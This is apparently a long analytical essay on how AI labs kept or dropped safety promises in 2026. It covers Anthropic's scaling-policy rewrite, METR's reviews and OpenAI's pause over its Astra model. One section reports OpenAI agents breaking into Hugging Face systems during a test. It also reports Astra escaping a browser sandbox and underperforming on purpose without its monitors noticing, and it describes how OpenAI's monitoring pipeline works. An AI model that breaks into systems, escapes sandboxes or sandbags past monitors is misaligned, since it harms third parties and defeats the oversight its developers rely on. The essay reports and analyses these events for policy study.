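Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, especially in biology. It had supported a long laboratory trial to determine whether its models were dangerous, but more powerful models become available before such trials finish. The second was that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade them, but the results were too ambiguous to do so.

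The third reason was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that stopping top-priority theft attempts by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

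Competition made this harder. If Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't, it would fall behind and, in its view, lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, while less careful developers took the lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original idea in 2023, led the work on version 3.0 and defended it. He argued that a rule improves a company's behaviour when its target is ambitious but achievable. The old policy had got many departments to cooperate on stopping users from tricking the models into helping with weapons, and he did not think Anthropic would have managed this without something like it. The higher levels had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the required security in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that a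 model was still below the threshold, whatever the evidence.

Karnofsky also denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main goal. He had wanted scaling policies to push companies into better safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He thought if Anthropic stopped alone, it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He did not rule out a future pause, but he did not think anyone could write down in advance when one would be wise.

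### Had people relied on a promise?

Many critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe it would pause, though they accepted that pausing alone might be a bad idea. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and another said that people had chosen jobs because of it. They argued that a policy isn't a commitment if the company can rewrite it once it starts to hurt the company. One critic also rejected the idea that careful companies must keep up with careless ones, arguing that a company that moves as fast as its most reckless rival is no longer careful.

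Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policy to change drastically and had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He did wish the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a promise to act alone.

The text of the old policy partly supports him. The first version had an escape clause for extreme emergencies, and Williams and Freund point out that the second version made it much broader. The new clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the promise to pause had been conditional on rivals since October 2024, but the condition was in a footnote. Elsewhere, Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses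 done right*. It was natural for readers to take this to mean that Anthropic would pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, or keep it and use the escape clause, which would tempt the company to play down the extra risk. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

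Their preference makes sense if Anthropic was going to break the promise. But even a promise that a company might break puts some pressure on it, because breaking it would be embarrassing, and Anthropic gave up that pressure in advance. Williams and Freund also worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse. By their count, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's.

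Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026 but did not restore the promise to pause. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the definition of the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a risk report and required the trust to approve the reviewers. The trust is a group of outsiders who help choose Anthropic's board. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

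### A threshold met under the new rules

The new policy depends on outsiders being able to check what Anthropic reports about itself. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tried to do this in autumn 2026. It is not a complete outsider, since its framework inspired Anthropic's first policy.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. METR thought this was probably true, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented it. It described the company's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. METR also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was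 weaker than it appeared.

In November METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, the estimated pace was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, and METR attributed most of the difference to AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic cut from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up too.

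Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Karnofsky had written in February that such thresholds might be less than two years away, and Anthropic reached this one in under nine months.

Under the earlier rules, Anthropic would probably have needed security against state-backed theft once it reached this threshold, and without it would have had to pause or openly use its escape clause. Version 3.0 instead requires it to work towards the relevant goals on its published list.

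METR's reviews also give some support to Karnofsky's side. A company that has to pause if it admits to crossing a threshold has good reason not to admit it, and in November Anthropic admitted to crossing one before it had observed the effect in its current models. It had also let METR see enough to publish unflattering conclusions, although Williams and Freund had found that version 3.0 requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances. But METR could only publish its findings, and the policy does not oblige Anthropic to slow down if a reviewer finds its evidence inadequate.

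### OpenAI pauses

OpenAI faced this question in summer 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then found that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, might be too good at hacking.

On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It began pausing any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, such as keeping the model in isolated environments with limited internet access.

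On 18 August OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

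During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm and are expected to stop the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

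The large training run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released the model two days later. In one test, Astra had broken out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer running the browser.

### Did OpenAI do what its policy required?

The relevant rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its scaling policy.

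| Rule in the framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced stricter controls on 7 August, before it was sure about Astra |
| Halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate standards for safeguards | Paused the work that did not meet its new standards and let the rest continue |
| Keep the risk of severe harm low during development as well as after release | Added isolation and monitoring, and held back its largest run until 28 August |
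| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Still described the update as future work on 18 August |

OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. It can defend this on the wording, because the rule calls for a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* the standards, and OpenAI did that around the time it first suspected the model was Critical. It also did not formally classify Astra as Critical until September, after the large run had restarted. But "halt further development" suggests something more drastic than letting some tasks continue while others wait.

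The rule was open to this reading because, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out, OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. So in August OpenAI had to write the standard, decide whether its work met that standard, and judge whether the result was safe enough to release. An internal group advises on such decisions, a committee of the board oversees them, and OpenAI's leaders have the final say.

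OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. Monitoring depends partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI judged the release safe because Astra behaved better in other tests. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, its predecessor, with its normal safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it is most reassuring if Astra behaves the same way outside tests, and this is harder to confirm when a model reveals less of its reasoning.

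OpenAI's framework let it weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it said so publicly. None of its announcements about Astra in August and September used that clause. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing down one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Karnofsky had doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a scaling policy. A delay of a few weeks is too short to prove him wrong, but OpenAI had partly kept a promise similar to the promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped six months earlier.

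### The policy or the break-in?

It is unclear how much of this was due to the policy, because the break-in would have been a good reason to stop even without one. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That account makes the company look more prudent than if it had acted only after an accident.

OpenAI's own account fits the alternative better, at least for the two-week pause. It restricted its research models immediately after the break-in, before it had any concerns about Astra's level. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its systems more secure. The pause covered models besides Astra, while the framework's rule applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level.

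The framework probably mattered more for Astra itself. Without it, OpenAI would have had no public definition of "Critical" to test the model against and less reason to announce within a day that the model might meet it. OpenAI might have repaired its systems after the break-in, released Astra and described it as excellent at finding software flaws. OpenAI seems to have put its largest run on hold both because the break-in showed that its research systems were not secure and because Astra's results showed that the next models would be better at exploiting them.

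This also affects how much credit the early safety researchers deserve for the pause. They deserve some because the idea that a model's abilities alone may be a reason to stop came through Christiano and ARC Evals, but little for a company's decision to repair its systems after an accident, which almost any business would make.

### Staff as enforcers

Lab employees can see a promise being broken long before outsiders can, and in 2026 they had unusual power to object. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best AI researchers were so scarce that some had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that one OpenAI investor thought chief executives had to put safety first to keep them. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition called "pacing the frontier". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly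 attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

Staff pressure seems to have changed some decisions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. The staff were probably not the only cause, because Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a public backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable.

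Employees don't always use this power for safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, the main body able to overrule Altman, dismissed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and they forced the board to bring him back within five days.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked for an independent audit. Wang had contributed to the 2020 report in which OpenAI's policy staff called for red-teaming.

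A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about how hard Astra was to monitor, and wrote that the story had harmed their work. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a shared promise not to build models that nobody can monitor. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

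OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she said the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. By her account, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI repeated on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found clear violations. According to Forlini, the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no details, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

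Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the published evidence. The researchers' account is more detailed, and Wang admitted to something that reflects badly on her. But they were defending their reputations, and a company with a model that can break into well-protected systems has good reason to be strict about information. The researchers also wrote that OpenAI was developing policies for the investigation as it went along, so the rules were unsettled.

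The dismissals may weaken staff enforcement whoever is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its employees still don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so they can't tell how much they may safely share with an outside auditor, and cautious employees will share less. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit METR's access, and asked it to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They also credited Wang with coining "pacing", a word that appears in the petition's name and in the title of the announcement OpenAI made in August, about six weeks before it dismissed her.

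### What makes a norm hold

How much a lab stood to lose explains a lot about whether it kept to its norms. OpenAI held back its largest run for weeks, and knew what it had to build before it could start again. Anthropic expected that its old rules might stop it for years, with no clear way to meet them, and changed the rules before that happened. Karnofsky's view that a target has to be achievable fits both cases. But it also means that these norms are weakest when a model is very dangerous and nobody yet knows how to make it safe, which is when the early safety researchers most wanted them to work.

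Vague promises were also easy to escape. OpenAI promised a team a fifth of its computing power over four years, then dissolved the team in the first year. Its rule about halting development was more specific, and in August 2026 the company at least had to explain how its actions fitted the rule. But precise wording helps only if people can tell when the condition has been met, and Anthropic found that they often couldn't in biology.

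Above all, in each of these cases the company that made the promise also decided whether it had kept it. METR could criticise and staff could sign petitions or resign. Both had some effect, but a lab can limit a reviewer's access and dismiss an employee. Labs don't have that kind of control over the law, and California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. That could make existing promises harder to break, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic already keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change its scaling policy without changing what the law requires of it.

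Testing and publication have lasted best among the parts of scaling policies, but they are easy for companies to keep up, and other pressures might have produced them anyway. The promise to stop, which owes most to the early safety researchers and their circle, has lasted less well. By the end of 2026, Anthropic, the first company to make the promise, had withdrawn it, and OpenAI had honored a version of it for a few weeks, prompted by a break-in.

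## Did safety norms spread through people changing jobs?

Many of the early safety researchers at OpenAI later left. By 2026, members of this group had founded a rival company and a testing organisation and worked for two governments, and one had returned to join the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. If people take their practices with them to new jobs, these moves could explain why labs that compete so hard have such similar rules.

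| When | Who | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2019–20 | Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | DeepMind |
| December 2020 to early 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and others | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Early 2021 | Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI |
| 2021 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| 2022 | Beth Barnes | OpenAI | ARC Evals, later METR |
| 2024 | Irving | DeepMind | The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute |
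| 2024 | Christiano | ARC | The US AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic, then the start-up Thinking Machines in February 2025 |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI, as head of preparedness |
| September 2026 | Christiano | The US institute's successor | The OpenAI Foundation's board, while still a government adviser |
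| September 2026 | Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR |
| September 2026 | Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Independent safety research |

Scandinaro, Benton and Engels belong to a later generation, but their moves help to test whether norms still spread through job changes. Irving has had the most employers. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* also lists an earlier job at Google Brain, and in 2026 he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the British institute to start a non-profit.

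### Why Anthropic's founders left

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure. It said he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research (OpenAI, 2020). Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come".

The founders' explanations have become less polite since then. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei described a group who shared certain beliefs about AI, trusted each other and wanted to work together. He later said at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that the group had not felt OpenAI's leaders were taking safety seriously. In an interview reported by The Decoder, he said he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity. He had led the GPT-3 project,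 but people above him made the main decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. In a June interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he said he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust.

His sister, Daniela Amodei, gave a gentler account in an interview published by McDowell (2026), telling an audience at Stanford that the founders were "running towards something, versus running away from something". Former employees gave a third account in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Several of them said the group thought OpenAI's leaders weren't serious enough about safety and couldn't be trusted to control such a powerful technology, and some said that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also contributed.

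Amodei's criticism grew sharper as the two companies became direct rivals, which is a reason to treat it with caution. The friendly notice of 2020 isn't much more reliable, because both sides wanted a civil parting. But no founder in any of these accounts names a safety practice that OpenAI had refused to adopt. The founders seem to have left over who would make the decisions and whether those people could be trusted with them. That would explain why Anthropic's early practices looked so much like OpenAI's.

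The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its first incorporation papers, quoted by Willison (2026), committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed the ending to "the long term benefit of humanity".

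Dubach's *Two Anthropics* divides the founders' case for starting another lab into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so labs that care about safety have to be at the frontier. The second is that if those labs compete on safety, their rivals will have to improve too, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

### The critics' reply

Anthropic had planned to do less product development, but by November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees and shares worth about $1 trillion. On the day it went public, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

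Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, made a more specific complaint based on the document Anthropic published for investors. In his reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also concluded that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Nolan that the company had set out to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially".

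Anthropic has certainly succeeded commercially, but it is harder to say whether its founding made the industry more careful or just added a competitor. Amodei has described the years since he left OpenAI as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab, though the comparison is weaker because the two labs affect each other. In 2022 Anthropic held back its first chatbot, Claude, for about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. By Mallaby's account, a false rumour about Claude hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint probably cost it a great deal of money, but its existence seems to have been enough to speed up OpenAI.

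This doesn't show that the founders should have stayed. If Amodei is right that he had little say over OpenAI's releases while he worked there, he might not have slowed ChatGPT by staying. But the critics are right that a new lab's good practices have to be weighed against the pressure it puts on other labs, and the founders' first claim gives them a reason to discount that pressure.

### What a person can carry

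When researchers change jobs, a method is the easiest thing for them to take along, especially when much of it is know-how. The clearest case is Olah, who helped to create mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Anthropic had a team working on it from early on, although Amodei said the work had no commercial value for about the first four years. A new company with commercial rivals probably wouldn't have started such a team unless one of its founders was already committed to the subject.

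Written policies can spread more easily than other norms without people changing jobs. Anyone can copy a published policy, and an unpublished draft normally belongs to the employer. But a former employee can bring knowledge of why a rule is worded as it is and which parts the engineers ignored.

The expectations people bring from earlier jobs are harder to document but may matter more for norms. Someone who has worked on a launch with months of outside testing will probably be alarmed by a launch without it and will ask where the tests are, so a promise made by one company becomes a standard that people apply to another.

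People also bring trust with them when they change jobs, and Anthropic's seven founders had little left to build. Daniela Amodei said that she and her brother had managed all the others at OpenAI, and that she had known Olah and another founder, Jared Kaplan, for about 15 years. Two others, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, had been roommates. Trust between former colleagues also connects organisations. When OpenAI let outsiders test whether GPT-4 could survive by itself, it chose a group founded by Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. OpenAI might have been slower to show an unreleased model to strangers.

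Research on other industries suggests when employers are likely to learn from the people they hire. Song, Almeida and Wu's "Learning-by-Hiring" (2003) used patents to follow engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. The new employers learned more when they were less tied to their existing research and when the engineer's expertise was far from their own. If AI labs follow that pattern, a start-up with no set habits should absorb more from its recruits than an established lab would. But the study measured learning through patents, which don't record habits such as delaying risky products.

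### Human feedback followed the people

Training from human feedback is a good example of a practice that spread through people changing jobs. The group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and by 2022 Anthropic was publishing tests of models it had trained this way. It had also begun to change the method, partly because its founders knew the method's faults. In the new version, which Anthropic calls constitutional AI, people write down a set of principles, a copy of the model checks answers against them, and training pushes the model towards answers that comply. Amodei told Fortune that training on human ratings can be opaque, because the only reason behind an answer may be the average opinion of the raters, while written principles can be inspected.

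Irving's move also suggests that safety norms spread through people changing jobs. He built OpenAI's team for training language models on human preferences before moving to DeepMind. When Filan interviewed him for *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), his new team had recently taught a language model to support its claims with quotations and studied how much uncertainty to attach to a reward model's scores. The delay of two years or more doesn't count against this explanation, because DeepMind first needed a large language model to work on.

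Irving brought DeepMind experience of applying the idea to language. He can't have brought the idea itself, because DeepMind had co-written the original paper in 2017. Leike made a similar move in the opposite direction, arriving at OpenAI about a year before it made InstructGPT its default model.

Labs that none of these people joined were slow to adopt the method, even though anybody could read the 2017 paper. In early 2023, a critic of Christiano's pointed out that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities to have built its own version. In more than five years, publication had done less to spread the method than a few people changing jobs. ChatGPT's success then gave every company a reason to learn it, whether or not it could hire someone from OpenAI. For this practice, job moves probably mattered most in the years before it was obviously profitable.

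### Scaling policies did not need a mover

OpenAI published its scaling policy three months after Anthropic, and DeepMind eight months after. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. That is true of OpenAI, overstated for DeepMind, and wrong for companies such as Meta and xAI, which published theirs only after promising governments a framework.

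No known job change explains these dates. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's work, was a professor at MIT and had not come from Anthropic or ARC. OpenAI did hire Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, but more than two years later (The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). By then OpenAI had published two versions of its framework, so Scandinaro took over an existing practice. OpenAI had also had trouble keeping a leader for this work. Madry had moved to a job on AI reasoning in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported, and a later official responsible for catastrophic risks had stepped down in April 2025.

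He may still have changed how OpenAI applied its rules. Six months after he arrived, OpenAI held back its largest training run, which it had never done before. But the timing alone is weak evidence of his influence, because the rule about halting development was older than his appointment, the break-in at Hugging Face was a more immediate cause, and OpenAI didn't credit him with the decision in its announcements.

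Daniel Kokotajlo's account gives a better reason to doubt that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI's governance staff in 2022, on "the plan that we had as of 2022". People at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry would test for long-term risks, get companies to commit to responses when models crossed dangerous thresholds, and offer the results as a template for laws. That is a fair description of a scaling policy, a year before Anthropic published one. Kokotajlo was speaking two years later and was angry with OpenAI for opposing a bill, so he may have remembered the plan as neater than it was. If he is broadly right, the idea was already circulating among people who knew each other, and Anthropic's contribution was to publish first, which made the other companies look late.

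Earlier job changes may have helped even with the spread of safety frameworks. By 2023, former members of one OpenAI team worked at ARC and Anthropic and still had colleagues at OpenAI, so proposals could travel quickly among them. Comparing dates can't show whether a company got an idea through these contacts or from a rival's website. But Samsung and Zhipu AI also promised to write frameworks, and neither needed to hire anyone from this group to do so. Once a policy was public and governments wanted more of them, other companies could easily copy it.

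### Did the habit of waiting leave OpenAI?

If a practice depends on particular people, it should weaken at a lab after they leave. Withholding a model from release is a good test because several people who signed the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, including Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later founded Anthropic.

People who moved to Anthropic kept the habit of holding back models. The company delayed Claude's release in 2022, and in 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale. Daniela Amodei told a Stanford audience that customers wanted the model, but that it would be irresponsible to release it before software makers had finished repairing their products.

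At OpenAI the result was mixed. Two years after the group left, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT, though competition is enough to explain the hurry. During the same months it had experts testing GPT-4, and it didn't release that model until about seven months after it began recruiting them. In 2026 it delayed Astra. So the practice survived the departure of many of its first supporters, perhaps because others had learned it from them.

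### People also move towards a practice

A researcher may move to a lab because it already has a norm, rather than bringing the norm there. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, partly because he was frustrated by obstacles to publishing his research at DeepMind (Willison, in *Career Update*). He chose Anthropic because he expected it to let researchers publish, and Google lost someone who had been pressing for openness.

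When enough people choose employers this way, a practice becomes more concentrated, because the careful lab gains careful staff and the other lab has fewer people to complain. From outside, this looks much like spread, since safety researchers and safety practices turn up in the same places. That is one reason to be suspicious of a simple count of job moves.

Several later moves were to bodies that assess the labs. Irving spent about eight years in industry and came to think that even a lab that wanted to put safety ahead of economic pressure was "not in a position where that's easy to do", he told TIME for its article *Geoffrey Irving*. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave coordination between developers as a reason for working in government. AISI also recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI. The UK government described her as a pioneer of safety protocols.

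Benton reached a similar view at Anthropic. Two weeks after he left, he argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that the public can't demand restraint if it can't see what the labs are doing. He wanted companies to report dangerous incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models were improving, and let independent reviewers check their safety frameworks against minimum standards. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported Engels's departure in the same week.

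People like these give an outside body a sense of what a lab could have tested or disclosed and didn't, which is hard to get from published documents. But they can no longer object in the meeting where somebody decides to launch.

### What the moves cost

Departures can leave a lab with too few safety staff to challenge anyone. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. He told Goldman he thought it was "just people sort of individually giving up." OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. The estimate comes from one former employee and leaves out people who worked on the safety of current products, but he named enough of those who had left to make a large loss believable.

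Other labs gained from some of these departures. Schulman and Leike both went to Anthropic, and *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that OpenAI's safety lead, Lilian Weng, later joined Thinking Machines. Such a move helps if the researcher does more good at the new lab than at the old one. A tenth safety expert at a lab that already listens to nine probably adds less than the only expert at another lab. By that reasoning, it was wasteful for so many to gather at Anthropic, even if each person had good reasons for going.

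The other danger is that people who have worked together for a decade make the same mistakes. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Critics of that community, including Andrew Ng and Meta's then chief scientist, Yann LeCun, thought its members exaggerated the threat to humanity and would get laws passed that stifled useful work. The critics' confidence that AGI was decades away looks much less justified in 2026 than it did in 2024. But they were right that a circle of friends can mistake agreement for independent confirmation. If four labs have the same threshold, they may have got it from the same few people rather than reached it separately.

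Kokotajlo worried about a different kind of groupthink. He said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most colleagues believe and on what is profitable, so he wasn't surprised that each lab concluded the world would be better off if it won the race. Moving to a competing lab doesn't solve this problem. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Anthropic's founders had made much the same argument for starting the company.

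Shared history also makes oversight awkward. METR is about to employ a former member of the safety team whose work it reviews, though its harsh reports on Anthropic in autumn 2026 suggest that old ties haven't softened its reviews. Axios reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit, but the OpenAI Foundation specifies that he is only a non-voting observer at the company. He sits on the foundation's safety committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. He also remains an adviser to the American government. In that role he has agreed to stay out of everything that concerns OpenAI and out of all evaluations of AI models, including those of OpenAI's rivals, even though he is one of the people who did most to establish such evaluations.

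## Which norms came from AI ethics researchers instead?

AI ethics researchers, who study harms from systems already in use, were working on system cards and pre-launch audits before OpenAI or Anthropic published a system card. People now tend to think of these practices as safety work. The ethics researchers were building their own groups in the same companies at about the same time as the early safety teams. Margaret Mitchell started Google's Ethical AI team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-leader the next year. Gebru came from Microsoft, which had a research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE). DeepMind opened a unit called Ethics & Society in October 2017, about a year after it hired its first full safety team. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Deborah Raji, then a student in Toronto, worked with members of these groups.

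### Testing companies without their permission

Buolamwini had found that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her face. One likely reason was that companies tested such software mainly on light-skinned people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photos and 86.2% of another.

Buolamwini and Gebru put together a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point medical scale. In spring 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female.

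| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM could have advertised its product as 88% accurate, even though it was wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women. Those women appeared in 21% of the portraits but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors.

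To check whether poorer photographs of Africans explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. Everyone Microsoft's product misclassified in that group was a darker-skinned woman. They did not conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors, because the training photos might also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a man or a woman.

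*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's was still wrong about 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's about 22.5%.

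This is good evidence, though not proof, that naming a company can get it to fix a product, since the largest improvement came where the audit had found the worst results. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies may also have tuned their products to the published test.

The audit's independence matters as much as its numbers. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies' permission because the products were already on sale. ARC could test GPT-4 before its launch only because OpenAI gave it access, and METR still depends on the labs for access. Buolamwini and Gebru's method works only on released products, so outsiders can't use it to find out what an unreleased model can do.

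### From a datasheet to a system card

In March 2018 Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper about the data that AI systems learn from. It proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet a manufacturer supplies with an electronic component. The document would explain why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and what it should not be used for.

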